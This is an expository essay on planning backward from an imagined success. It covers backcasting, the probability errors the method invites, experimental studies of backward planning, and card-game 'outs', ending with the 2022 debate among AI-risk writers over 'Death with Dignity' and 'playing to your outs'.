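# Reasoning backward from imagined success stories, and the errors it invites

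## What is reasoning backward from an imagined success?

Reasoning backward from an imagined success is a way of planning for distant or difficult goals. The planner imagines having reached the goal, asks what must have happened along the way, and starts work on those things now. Companies do this in strategy workshops, energy analysts do it for whole countries, and military staffs do it before an operation. The method is appealing because people who start from what they already know how to do tend to keep doing it, whether or not it leads toward the goal. But it also invites errors that are hard to notice while using it, because a well-told account of success can feel like knowledge of how success comes about.

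A *success story* describes how people reached a goal, as a sequence of events starting from now. *Backchaining* means starting from a goal, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until the answer is something one can do now. Someone who wants fresh bread on the table at seven needs a hot oven at six, shaped dough by five and flour in the house before that, so they go to the shop. They can plan this way without believing that the bread will turn out well.

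*Success-conditioned backchaining* adds the belief, at least for the length of the exercise, that the goal was reached. The planner then sets priorities by what the imagined success contains. In a reader's comment under the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, an article about planning in reverse, a consultant describes opening strategy sessions this way. Clients imagine a date four years ahead and list the markets, products and processes they have introduced by then. They then write out the year-by-year plan "that you used" to get there, and the past tense leads them to explain an achievement instead of weighing a proposal.

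The usual alternative is *forward planning*: starting from the present and working out what each available action would lead to, bad outcomes included.

### The procedure

Suppose a charity wants to end malaria transmission in one district within ten years. Mosquitoes carry malaria from person to person, so ending transmission means that nobody in the district catches it from a local mosquito any more.

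The staff begin by describing the success. Ten years have gone by, the clinics have seen no locally caught case for a long while, and the whole district knows why: the vaccine programme worked. Then they ask what must have come just before. Transmission must have died out because nearly everyone had protection at the same time, and the protection lasted. Before that, health teams must have given nearly everyone the full course. Before that, somebody approved the vaccine and somebody paid for it, and earlier still somebody developed it. Turned round into the order of events, the story has four steps:

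1. Developers produce a vaccine that stops people from passing malaria on.
2. The government approves it, and donors pay for enough doses.
3. Health teams get the full course to nearly everyone in the district.
4. Protection lasts long enough for transmission to die out.

The last part of the procedure is to turn the story into priorities. The charity cannot invent a vaccine or make protection last, but it can prepare for step 3 by buying cold storage, training vaccinators and setting up records of who has had which dose. It puts these tasks at the top of its list and removes anything that has no place in the story.

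When a planner asks what must have happened for a plan to succeed, some answers are necessary for any success, while others are only one way to succeed. Transmission in the district can end only if infected people stop infecting others through mosquitoes, so that step is part of every possible success. A vaccine is one of several ways to achieve it. Both steps answer the same question and appear in the same list, and nothing in the list shows which one is necessary.

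Professional versions of the procedure are longer and more careful. In *backcasting*, a method of futures studies, planners choose a desired future and work back to the policies that would lead there. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, divide it into four stages: define the problem, describe a desirable future, work out routes connecting it to the present, and choose interventions to begin following those routes. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, compared five published step lists, most of them for energy planning. In all five, planners describe the present situation before they work out a route. This order is sensible because the route has to connect the goal to the planner's actual situation. The charity's staff skipped describing the present, as people often do in a one-day workshop.

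### Where the method comes from

Aristotle described this kind of reasoning in *Nicomachean Ethics*. A doctor, he wrote, takes healing as his goal and does not deliberate about whether to pursue it. He asks what would achieve it, then what would make that possible, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself. He then stops deliberating and acts, starting with the last step he found.

Its modern history in policy begins with energy. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, compared two fifty-year futures for the United States, one that extended existing trends and another that "works backward from a strategic goal". He argued that planners who moved forward in small steps would never see the second. John Robinson later named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which describes setting policy goals first and then working out how a country could meet them.

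Military staffs do something similar when they define an *end state*, the conditions that should hold when the operation is over, and derive tasks from it. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, ask one another for "success stories", accounts of how a given line of research would contribute to a good outcome.

### Direction, assumption and choice of story

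Planning backward can combine three things: the order in which the planner lists the steps, the assumption that success occurs, and the decision to work from one story. Any of them can be present without the others, but discussions of planning backward tend to treat them as one.

The order of the steps is the most visible of them and logically the least important. Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), who studied how planning affects motivation, define backward planning purely as listing the steps in reverse chronological order, and forward planning as listing them in chronological order. (This sense of "forward planning" is narrower than the one above, which concerns what the planner works out and not the order in which the steps are listed.) Reversing a finished list changes none of the claims in it, so the vaccine story is equally likely whether the staff read it from step 1 to step 4 or from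 step 4 to step 1. Working in reverse might still change which steps people think of, but that is a question for experiments.

Aristotle's doctor also reasons backward from a goal, but he doesn't settle on a single story or assume success. If several means seem available, he considers which is easiest and best. If he reaches an impossible step, such as needing money he cannot get, he gives up the search. The goal is fixed only in the sense that it is what he is asking about. "Nobody can" is a possible answer to "How could we end malaria here?" but not to "We ended malaria here; how did we do it?"

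Planners can also assume success without reasoning backward from it. A planner might suppose that the district is free of malaria in ten years and then write several quite different histories of the decade, each beginning with this year. Even work called backcasting may run forward. Wilson and colleagues note that some projects work their routes back from the future, while others outline them from the present with the end-point in mind.

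Backcasting, as its practitioners describe it, does not have to assume that anyone will reach the desired future. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends the method to officials when it is unclear how to achieve a desired future or whether that future is feasible. On that reading, the exercise is supposed to help determine feasibility. The department also advises officials to identify a range of possible futures in a separate exercise beforehand, and it warns that people can be over-optimistic even when they work backward.

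A single story need not end at a goal. The official energy projections that Lovins attacked followed one line forward from the present, adding power station to power station, and nobody had chosen where it would end. A single story can also be a deliberate device. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay addressed to people in AI safety, recommends backchaining from one very concrete scenario and then checking whether each step is realistic. The scenario serves as a test, and the writer does not expect events to follow it. Someone who cannot tell even one story in which their work helps has probably chosen the wrong work. The writer admits that the test is fairly weak. Telling one's friends about a danger passes it easily, and passing shows only that an action could help, not that it is the best thing to do.

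Success-conditioned backchaining in its common form, the form the charity used, has all three features. This is why people arguing about "planning backward" are so often talking about different things. A defender may be praising the habit of starting from the goal while a critic is attacking the assumption of victory or the neglect of every route except one, and both could be right. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) sets out a common way of sorting studies of the future by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how somebody can reach a specific target. A success story belongs with the last question, and problems arise when the people who wrote it begin to treat it as a prediction of what will happen.

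### Three ideas from probability

Weighing up the method takes a little probability theory. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the share of the cases with Y that also have X:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

The probability that a success has some feature can be very different from the probability that something with that feature succeeds. Imagine 1,000 new restaurants, of which 100 are still open after ten years. Suppose 90 of the survivors and 810 of the 900 that closed had a website. The probability that a survivor had a website is then 90 percent, but the probability that a restaurant with a website survived is only 10 percent (90 out of 900). Restaurants without a website also had a 10 percent chance of surviving (10 out of 100), so in these figures having a website has no connection with survival,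 even though nearly all the survivors had one.

Someone who imagines a success and looks at what it contains is estimating the first kind of number, P(action | success). To decide whether to take the action, they need to know how much it would change the chance of success. They can estimate that by comparing the second kind of number, P(success | action), with the chance of success without the action, but the comparison can mislead if the people who take the action differ in other ways from those who don't.

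A *conjunction* is several things all being true. It can never be more probable than any one of them, because every case in which all of them hold is also a case in which each of them holds. To find its probability, one multiplies, taking each thing given the ones before it. The chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart is 13 in 52. Given that it was, the chance that the next is also a heart is 12 in 51, and the chance of both is 1 in 17. The vaccine story is a conjunction of four steps, so its probability is

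P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × P(step 4 | steps 1, 2 and 3)

Each step added to the story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, although the added detail may well make the story more convincing.

*Alternative paths*, by contrast, make success more likely. A path is one distinct way in which events could lead to success, and a goal with many paths can be likely even when each path is not. When two dice are thrown, a double six can come up in only one way, with a chance of 1 in 36. A total of seven can come up in six ways (1 and 6, 2 and 5, and so on, counting which die shows which number). Each of these is as unlikely as the double six, but together they have a chance of 1 in 6. Their chances can be added because no two of them can happen on the same throw. Real paths often overlap or depend on the same piece of luck, and adding their chances then gives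 too high a figure.

### The charity's choice

The charity's goal has more than one path too. Apart from the vaccine story, its staff could list six others, each less likely than the vaccine:

- Local health workers test and treat every fever so quickly that infected people rarely infect a mosquito.
- New insecticides on bed nets and walls cut biting far enough for transmission to collapse.
- Several rounds of medicine for the whole population clear the parasite.
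- Engineers drain or treat the water in which the mosquitoes breed.
- Incomes rise, and families move into houses with screened windows and sound roofs.
- Neighbouring districts get rid of malaria, new infections stop arriving, and the remaining local ones die out.

The charity can fund one of two things. Option A is the cold storage, vaccinators and records needed to deliver a vaccine. Option B is a network of local health workers, together with surveillance to find, record and trace cases and so show where malaria remains. A is step 3 of the vaccine story and has little use outside it. B is not a step in that story, but it would help on most of the other six paths, whether by treating patients, handing out medicine or showing the sprayers and engineers where to go.

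Success-conditioned backchaining from the vaccine story allocates all the money to A. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the vaccine story is, how likely the other six paths are combined, and how much difference each option would make on each path. The staff considered none of these factors when they set their priorities, because the procedure did not require it.

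## Does planning backward work better than planning forward?

The order in which people work out their steps is the easiest part of the method to test, because an experimenter can reverse it without changing the goal, the deadline or anyone's beliefs about success. Working backward saves effort when few routes lead to the goal, and it leads people to predict later, probably more realistic, finishing dates for everyday tasks. The evidence that it increases motivation and confidence is weaker.

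### The cost of a search

If a route to a goal is d steps long and each step offers b options, there are b^d possible sequences of steps, a number that grows very fast as the route gets longer. With five options at each of six steps, a planner who works forward from the present and checks every sequence has 5^6 = 15,625 to check. But if only two things could have come just before the goal, two before each of those, and so on back through six steps, a planner who works backward from the goal has only 2^6 = 64 sequences to check, and finds the same route with less than half a percent of the work.

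In *Why people predict backward or forward*, an account of their own research, the psychologists Paul Sharp and Eran Eldar illustrate this with a maze. If a paper maze has many dead ends and only one route to the exit, someone who traces it from the entrance keeps running into dead ends, which they would avoid by tracing back from the exit.

Planning backward saves effort only when the goal is precise and there are few ways to reach it. Someone who must reach an island by Friday evening, when only one ferry sails there and only one bus meets the ferry, can plan most of the trip backward without making a choice. Planning forward from their front door, they would have dozens of directions to choose from. The malaria charity's goal was also precise, but there were still seven ways to reach it. With a vague goal, the advantage can disappear or reverse. "A healthier district" could describe many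 end states, each with many possible causes, so a planner working back from it may face more branches than one who starts with the clinics, staff and money available today.

The charity's staff didn't notice how much work planning backward can take because they wrote down only one predecessor for each step. A search with one option per step covers only one sequence, however long the route is. Theirs took little work because nobody looked at the other six paths.

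Searching forward also wastes effort, because most of the steps a planner can take lead nowhere useful. Searching backward finds steps that would help, but nobody can take some of them. When both searches take a lot of work, the planner can work from both ends toward the middle. With five options per step in either direction, a six-step plan has 15,625 possible sequences when searched from one end, but searching three steps from each end produces only 125 + 125 = 250. The planner still has to find two that join up.

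### Which direction people choose

In most models of decision-making, people predict forward, from possible actions to their consequences. In *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, Sharp and Eldar (2024) tested whether people switch between forward and backward prediction when that would save effort. They ran six experiments with 1,299 participants and registered their study plans in advance.

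Participants first learned what tended to lead to what in a small artificial world. On each of many trials, they saw an emoji, took an action and saw which emojis came next. The researchers then announced that certain emojis were worth a large reward, and participants had to choose the actions most likely to reach those emojis. They got no feedback while choosing, so they had to rely on predictions they had already formed.

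Some of these worlds were "diverging", meaning that possible later events outnumbered possible earlier ones, so tracing back from an outcome took fewer predictions than tracing forward to all the outcomes. In "converging" worlds, earlier events outnumbered later ones, and working forward took fewer predictions. Participants predicted backward in the diverging worlds and forward in the converging ones, whether they had to plan one action or two in a row.

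To tell the two strategies apart, Sharp and Eldar made some starting emojis more common than others, because backward prediction favors common starting points. Suppose a participant has started from a trident 80 times and reached the rewarded emoji 40 times, and has started from a shell 20 times and reached it 16 times. The shell is the better choice because it leads to the reward 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the trident. But 40 of the 56 rewards came after starting from the trident, so someone who remembers what usually came before the reward will pick the trident.

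Sharp and Eldar acknowledge this bias in their model of backward prediction, which is efficient but not strictly accurate because it does not adjust for base rates. The error is to confuse P(action | success) with P(success | action), and it arises here without a story, optimism or any interest in the outcome beyond a reward. A person could correct for it by tracking how often each starting point occurs, but that takes some of the effort that working backward was supposed to save.

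It is also unclear how people know which direction to use. In *Humans employ forward and backward prediction strategies adaptively in different situations* (2024), Sharp told Medical Xpress that people might work out which kind of prediction takes less effort while they are learning, or might learn both kinds and choose between them later. Either way, the participants had many trials to learn how the paths in the task branched, whereas a charity planning its first malaria campaign has had no such practice.

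### When people expect to finish

Planners also tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this *planning fallacy* in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When predicting, people focused on their plan for the task and paid little attention to relevant past experience, which they tended to explain away.

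People misjudge when they will finish much more than how many hours the work will take. A student may correctly expect an essay to take ten hours and still hand it in three days later than planned, because of a cold, a birthday and a late start.

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether planning in reverse would help. In each of four studies, they randomly divided people into three groups. One wrote a plan starting from the last step, another wrote one in chronological order, and the third got no instruction about order. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

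In Study 1, 232 students imagined that it was two in the afternoon and they had a date at a fancy restaurant at eight. They filled in a timeline of half-hour boxes, which ran from eight back to two for the backward planners. In Study 2, 136 students imagined a twelve-page paper due in two weeks, with a 2 percent bonus for each day they handed it in early. In Study 3, 147 students planned real projects they had to finish within a month, such as essays or a slideshow for a wedding. In Study 4, 187 adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, planned real projects due within two weeks.

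| Study and task | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: getting ready for a date | 31 minutes early | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2: imagined paper | 2.3 days early | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 3: own project, students | 2.8 days early | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 4: own project, online workers | 2.6 days early | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

In every study, the backward planners expected to finish closest to the deadline. In Studies 1 and 4 they also expected to start later, so their whole schedule moved toward the deadline. Planning direction had no consistent effect on how many hours participants expected to work.

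A later prediction is better only if people finish later than they expect. Of the four studies, only Study 4 tested this. Two weeks later, 125 of its 187 participants reported that they had finished, and when.

| Days before the deadline (Study 4) | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Too optimistic by | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

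The backward planners' error was too small to distinguish from zero, while both other groups were clearly too optimistic. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by leading people to predict later finish times, without a matching effect on when they actually finished.

Their figures support the first half of that claim better than the second. The backward planners' predictions were about 1.4 days less over-optimistic than those of the other two groups combined, but only about half of this difference comes from more cautious predictions, and the rest comes from finishing earlier. Compared with the people who got no instruction, they predicted almost the same date (2.8 days early against 3.0), so nearly all the improvement comes from finishing sooner. The difference in finishing times was not statistically significant and may well be due to chance, in which case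 so is a good part of the improvement in accuracy. The comparison also leaves out everyone who had not finished or did not reply, and the people who had not finished were presumably among the most over-optimistic.

Backward planners predicted later dates in four studies with different tasks, so that finding is fairly solid. The evidence that their predictions are more accurate comes from one study of 125 people, which needs repeating.

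### Why the predictions move

Wiese and colleagues proposed several explanations. Planning in an unfamiliar direction might disrupt the idealised story people usually tell themselves about a task. They might then notice steps they would have missed, think of obstacles, or feel they have new insights about the plan. Working back from the deadline might also make time seem to be coming toward them, which led people to predict longer times in earlier research.

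None of these explanations was supported consistently. Backward planners reported more insights in Studies 1, 2 and 4, but not in Study 3. They expected more obstacles in Studies 1 and 2, but not in Studies 3 and 4, which involved real projects. Their plans were clearly longer only in Study 1, with about 13 steps against 11 or 12. They were more likely to think of time as approaching them in the first three studies, but not in the fourth, which worded the question slightly differently. Statistical tests found that the number of steps and the insights accounted for the later predictions in Study 1, but found no such effect for any of the explanations in the other studies. The paper also pools the four studies, but the pooled averages are unreliable because its table of effect sizes lists almost identical numbers for Studies 1 and 4, which do not match Study 4's own results.

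A more mundane explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. Backward planners start at the deadline, so they may predict a date near it. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much anchoring contributed. They doubt that it is the whole explanation, because the backward planners wrote out a full plan before making their predictions and because anchoring alone should not make people think of more obstacles or steps. That second reason is strongest for Study 1, where those differences appeared together, and weakest for Study 3, where none of them was significant but the predictions still shifted.

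If planning backward makes people notice real obstacles, it should help with any task that has them. If it only pulls predictions toward the deadline, it will help people who tend to finish near the deadline and mislead people who tend to finish early.

Thinking about the end of a task can even shorten some estimates. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 101 students how long they would need to get ready for a date. Some first read about an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, and others about a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Those who read about the late step gave shorter estimates. They allowed less time for each activity rather than leaving any out, perhaps because picturing themselves getting dressed made the earlier steps feel like the past, so they imagined those steps less fully. The result does not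 contradict Wiese and colleagues, because these students estimated how long the preparation would take, not when they would finish, and did not write their plans backward. But it suggests that looking back from the end won't automatically make the earlier steps more vivid.

### Obstacles that people imagine and then ignore

Planners often think of obstacles without changing their predictions, which is another reason to doubt that obstacles explain the effect. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had students describe how they would complete a real assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts looked much like the best cases and mentioned an average of about half a problem each, while the worst cases mentioned nearly six.

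The students then said when they really expected to finish. Those who had written the worst case gave about the same answer as everyone else, 1.4 days before the deadline, although in their scenario they finished after it. Across all three groups, students predicted they would finish more than a day early, but on average they finished almost exactly at the deadline.

In further experiments, the researchers tried to make pessimistic scenarios influence predictions more. When they asked for three different scenarios in a row, the final prediction followed the first and most optimistic one. In another experiment, some students wrote the worst case before the best case, but the order made little difference. The worst-case scenarios in that experiment implied finishing 0.4 days early, and the best-case ones 3 days early. The students actually finished 0.7 days early, so the worst-case scenarios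 they ignored were more accurate than the best-case ones.

Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether people ignore worst cases because they seem far-fetched. They asked 98 students to write about completing their tax returns and told some of them to make the pessimistic scenario plausible. Those students did, but it made no difference to their predictions. Other students then read the scenarios and predicted when the writers would file. These readers did take the scenarios into account, predicting 22 days before the deadline after reading an optimistic scenario and 6 days before it after reading a pessimistic one.

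Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers were motivated to dismiss bad news about their own projects, perhaps because they felt they could overcome any problems. The readers also knew less about the writers' habits, which may explain part of the difference. The readers took the scenarios seriously, but their predictions were still about nine days too optimistic after the cheerful scenarios and about seven days too pessimistic after the gloomy ones.

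Adding a paragraph on what could go wrong may therefore achieve very little for someone planning from an imagined success. The people who wrote the plan can describe a plausible failure without changing their expectations. Wiese and colleagues hoped that backward planning would avoid this resistance, because planners would come across obstacles while making the plan and nobody would have to confront them. But their backward planners did not expect more obstacles on real projects, so the idea remains unconfirmed.

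### Motivation and confidence

A planner may care more about getting the work done than about predicting when it will be finished. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park and colleagues found that people who planned backward were more motivated, were more confident of reaching their goal, felt less time pressure and performed better than people who planned forward.

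*Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, a master's thesis from Vienna (Ünlü, 2024), summarises the four experiments. In the first, backward planners intended to put more effort into preparing for an exam or a job interview. In the second, people followed a seven-day study plan, and the backward planners completed more of it. In the third, students planned for a real exam. The two groups hoped for similar grades, but the backward planners scored higher. The fourth compared a midterm with a final exam, which is more complicated to prepare for. Planning backward helped with the final, but for the midterm it did not increase motivation, and the backward planners felt more pressed for time.

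Jooyoung Park, the first author, explained the pattern in a Quartz article, *the order in which you plan makes a difference*. People who plan forward keep encountering alternative routes and lose sight of the essential steps, while people who plan backward only have to ask what the next step requires. This branching argument would also explain why the benefit showed up for complex plans and not simple ones. But Park and colleagues asked people how clear their plan felt and did not count branches. A plan can feel clear because the planner has found the right route or because they have stopped thinking about the others.

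Park's article also reports a survey of 238 people who listed the steps for a task such as moving to another city or throwing a party. Fewer than a quarter wrote them strictly in chronological order. Park takes this to mean that people naturally plan in both directions, though the result would look the same if they wrote steps down as they came to mind, in no particular direction. But when Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked students about getting ready for a date, 95 out of 100 listed their activities strictly in order. Getting dressed has a familiar sequence, unlike moving house, so how people plan without instructions probably depends on how well they know the task.

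### Do the two results conflict?

Wiese and colleagues found that backward planners expect to finish later and sometimes foresee more trouble. This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that backward planners are more confident and feel less time pressure.

When someone will finish and whether they will finish are separate questions. A student who plans an essay backward may expect to finish it on Thursday instead of Tuesday, but also become surer of handing it in by Friday, having seen how the parts fit together. Wiese and colleagues asked only about dates, and in Study 3 they even excluded the 17 people who expected to miss their deadline.

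The findings on time pressure are harder to reconcile. People who expect to finish closer to the deadline have less time to spare, yet Park's backward planners felt less hurried when the goal was complex. Wiese and colleagues also measured perceived time pressure in some of their studies and found no consistent effect.

The main disagreement is about why planning backward works. Wiese and colleagues think it disrupts the usual story of success and draws attention to possible delays. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of Park's research suggests almost the opposite, that people who start at the goal assume their efforts succeeded, while planning forward from the present forces them to think about obstacles. If that is right, some of the extra confidence comes from the starting point rather than from anything the planner has learned. The better exam results suggest that at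 least part of that confidence was justified. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask the same people for both a completion date and a probability of success, and check both against what happened.

Two attempts to extend Park's findings have had mixed results. *Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019), a master's thesis that Buehler supervised, came closer to the way consultants use the method. Students described an ideal future self and then planned how to become that person, either backward or forward. Over three studies, there was some sign that planning backward raised motivation when the imagined future was near, but not when it was distant. It never made the future feel closer. Boulton calls the findings relatively inconsistent and advises companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

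Ünlü tried to reproduce part of Park's fourth experiment. The 104 participants imagined organising an event for a paper-clip company, with either one month or six months to go, and put nineteen ready-made tasks in order. Planning order made no difference to their motivation. Backward planners rated the exercise as more difficult than forward planners did, at 4.8 out of 7 against 3.4. They were also less confident of success with one month to go, but there was no significant difference with six months to go. These results don't support the claim in Ünlü's abstract that the thesis validates the advantages of backward planning for long-term goals.

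These results don't refute Park either. Ünlü had about 25 people in each group, enough to detect only a large effect, and the event they planned was imaginary. Participants were also given every task at the start, so planning backward could not help them discover a missing one. But Park and colleagues supplied the steps in some of their experiments and still found an effect on motivation, so supplying the tasks cannot fully explain why the results differ.

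### How far the evidence reaches

Most participants in the planning experiments were students, and most of the tasks were familiar and took between an afternoon and a month. Participants worked alone, with a fixed deadline and a good idea of what the task involved. Wiese and colleagues suggest that planning backward might help most with distant projects, because people picture the far future in a more simplified way. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and Boulton's results for distant visions do not support it. It is also unclear whether the method would work for groups.

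The experiments also all used tasks that students knew they could do, such as getting dressed for dinner or writing a twelve-page paper, so starting from the finished task assumed nothing doubtful. The malaria charity's staff do not know whether anyone can end transmission in the district within ten years, and listing the steps in a different order will not settle that.

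## When should a plan assume that success is possible?

There is a reasonable argument for planning as though somebody can end malaria transmission in the charity's district. If nobody can, every plan fails, so the staff lose nothing by planning for the case in which somebody can. This argument holds under conditions that are common in card games but rare for charities. Even then, it justifies only the assumption that success is possible, though people also use it to justify copying the details of an imagined success.

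### Why a player can ignore hopeless cases

Suppose a card player can only win or lose, cares about nothing else, and cannot affect the cards she hasn't seen. Call each possible arrangement of those cards a state, s, with probability P(s). Let w(a, s) be 1 if action a wins in state s and 0 if it loses. Her chance of winning with action a is then

P(win | a) = Σ P(s) × w(a, s)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. In other words, she adds the probabilities of the states in which the action wins. A state in which no action wins adds nothing to any action's total, and a state in which every action wins adds the same amount to each. Neither kind of state can change which action is best, so she can ignore both.

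In five-card draw poker, players may exchange some of their cards for new ones. Suppose a player holds the five, six, eight and queen of hearts and the nine of clubs, and has glimpsed an opponent's king of clubs. That leaves 46 cards she hasn't seen. All her chips are already in the pot, and she will win only if she gets a flush (five cards of one suit) or a straight (five ranks in a row). She can throw away the nine and hope for a heart, or throw away the queen and hope for a seven.

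Players call a card that would turn a losing position into a win an *out*. If she throws away the nine, her outs are the nine remaining hearts, which give her a 20 percent chance. If she throws away the queen, her outs are the four sevens, which give her a 9 percent chance. She loses with 34 of the 46 cards whatever she does, and wins with the seven of hearts either way, so her choice matters only if she draws one of the other eight hearts or three sevens.

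If she assumes that one of the twelve useful cards is coming, her chances become 9 in 12 and 4 in 12. Both are much too high as forecasts, but the ratio between them is still nine to four. This works in general because

P(win | a) = P(winnable) × P(win | a, winnable)

where "winnable" means that at least one action would win. P(winnable) is the same for every action, so multiplying by it cannot change their order, even if it is one in a thousand. The player does not need to feel hopeful, and she can expect to lose while choosing as if she could win.

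Bridge players have a rule of this kind. The declarer must win a certain number of tricks (the contract) without seeing her two opponents' cards. If she can make the contract only when the opponent on her left holds the king of spades, she plays as though he holds it. She can also draw conclusions from that assumption. If the bidding suggests that he is too weak to hold two kings, the king of hearts must be on her right, and she should play the hearts accordingly. This is good reasoning even if the king of spades is probably on her right, because if it is, she can't make the contract however she plays.

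### Where the rule stops working

Under the rule, a planner adds up the probabilities of all the states in which an action wins. Planning for only one of those states can lead to a worse choice. A poker player who pictures the seven arriving can describe exactly how she will win, but if she throws away the queen to match that picture, she gives up more than half of her chance. Planning for the most likely winning state can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a bridge declarer has one line of play that works in a single layout with a probability of 20 percent, and another that works in three different layouts with a probability of 12 percent each. The first line works in the most likely winning layout, but the second wins 36 percent of the time. The charity made the same mistake when it planned only for the vaccine.

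The rule also assumes that all ways of losing are equally bad. Suppose the poker player still has chips, the pot holds 60, and she must pay 20 to stay in and draw. With nine outs, she wins 60 chips in 9 cases out of 46 and loses 20 in the other 37, so staying in loses her about 4 chips on average. She should fold unless the pot holds more than 82. If she assumed a useful card was coming, she would pay almost any price to stay in.

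When the player cares about more than whether she wins, she has to replace w(a, s) with v(a, s), the value of what happens when she takes action a in state s, and the sum must again include states in which nobody can win. For the charity, these are the worlds in which malaria persists for the whole decade. Neither option reaches the goal in those worlds, but health workers who treat fevers still save lives every year, while unused cold storage does very little good.

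Unlike the player, whose choice doesn't change the order of the pack, planners can often change the facts they are making assumptions about. The charity might persuade the government to approve a vaccine sooner, but staff who assume approval because the plan is hopeless without it have no reason to spend anything on getting it. Planners can include such effects by replacing P(s) with the probability of s given the action. They can then no longer ignore a fixed set of hopeless states, because some states may be hopeless only if nobody acts.

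The hardest mistake to notice comes later, when people start treating the assumption as a belief. The bridge declarer assumes that the king of spades is on her left in order to choose a card, but she should use the real odds if she bets on where the king is. A company that cannot sell its medical device without a licence can sensibly design the device as though the regulator will grant one. But it should consider the real chance of approval before signing a ten-year factory lease, because it will owe the rent whatever the regulator decides.

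If a plan rests on three such assumptions, each independent and 30 percent likely to be true, all three hold in only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of worlds. Relying on them is reasonable if no plan can succeed without all three, because every plan then fails in the other 97.3 percent anyway. But if only the planner's favourite plan needs all three, other plans might succeed in some of those worlds. A plan that could work with any one of the assumptions would have a far better chance, because at least one holds in 66 percent of worlds.

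### Comfortable improbabilities and outs

People worried about advanced AI argued over this kind of planning in 2022. On 1 April that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post usually known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity would very probably not survive AI more capable than people, because nobody had a workable way to make it safe. He proposed that people aim to raise the log odds of survival and think of this as helping humanity die with more dignity.

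The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds is the same amount of progress, so going from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 counts as much as going from 50 percent to 67 percent. The scale does not change which action is best, since the action that raises the probability most also raises the log odds most. It is meant to keep people working when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero.

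Yudkowsky then described someone with a clever scheme who reasons that everyone will die anyway if it can't work, so they may as well assume that it can. This is the argument for ignoring hopeless states, and he had several objections to using it in practice. People who assume away one unwelcome fact tend to assume away the next one too, without keeping count, and soon they are planning for a world very different from the real one. He thought that anyone with a good argument for such an assumption could make only one.

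He also thought the argument leads people to plan for the wrong worlds. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and some people had kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready to use that opportunity. Any particular stroke of luck is much less likely than luck of some kind. Desperate schemes also often do harm or take resources from more realistic work.

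His objections match the ways the card player's rule breaks down. People fail to count their assumptions when they reuse them as beliefs, they assume a particular stroke of luck when they choose one winning state from many, and their schemes do harm when they fail. But the limit of one assumption is a rule of thumb that doesn't follow from the mathematics. A bridge declarer who can win only if two kings are in the right place should assume that both are. The limit makes sense as protection against the mistakes of people who don't count their assumptions and can't tell which ones every success requires.

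In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to his framing. Ladish found talk of dying demotivating and borrowed a different idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players who are far behind almost always lose if they try to limit the damage and make small gains. Good players instead ask what could still let them win, such as drawing a particular card or the opponent failing to draw one, and they play for that even if it is unlikely. They know they will probably lose, but they keep looking for a way to win until the game is over.

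Ladish saw the risk that people would use this as permission to assume whatever suited them. He told readers not to bet on one unlikely scheme, and said that someone with no outs should start looking for some, even though the search might take up most of their time. He also distinguished Yudkowsky's "comfortable improbabilities" from things that *have* to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. A successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to come together in time.

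The arithmetic supports him. Suppose success requires three independent steps, each with a 30 percent chance of working. Raising one of them to 40 percent raises the chance of success from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. The other two may well fail, but then nobody's work on any step would have led to success. Their low chances do matter to someone choosing between this work and something like treating patients, which has value whether or not the larger goal succeeds. The argument also applies only to steps that every success requires. As the vaccine story showed, those steps look just like optional ones when a planner puts both in the same list.

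Readers replying under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* criticized the comparison with card games. One commenter wrote that people dealing with the real world, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. They may mistake something for an out, and they may have thought of only a small share of the outs that exist. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of will feel that they are playing to their outs, but may be ruining others they never noticed. They can make this mistake without deciding that no one else will ever find a better approach, simply by forgetting to ask whether someone might.

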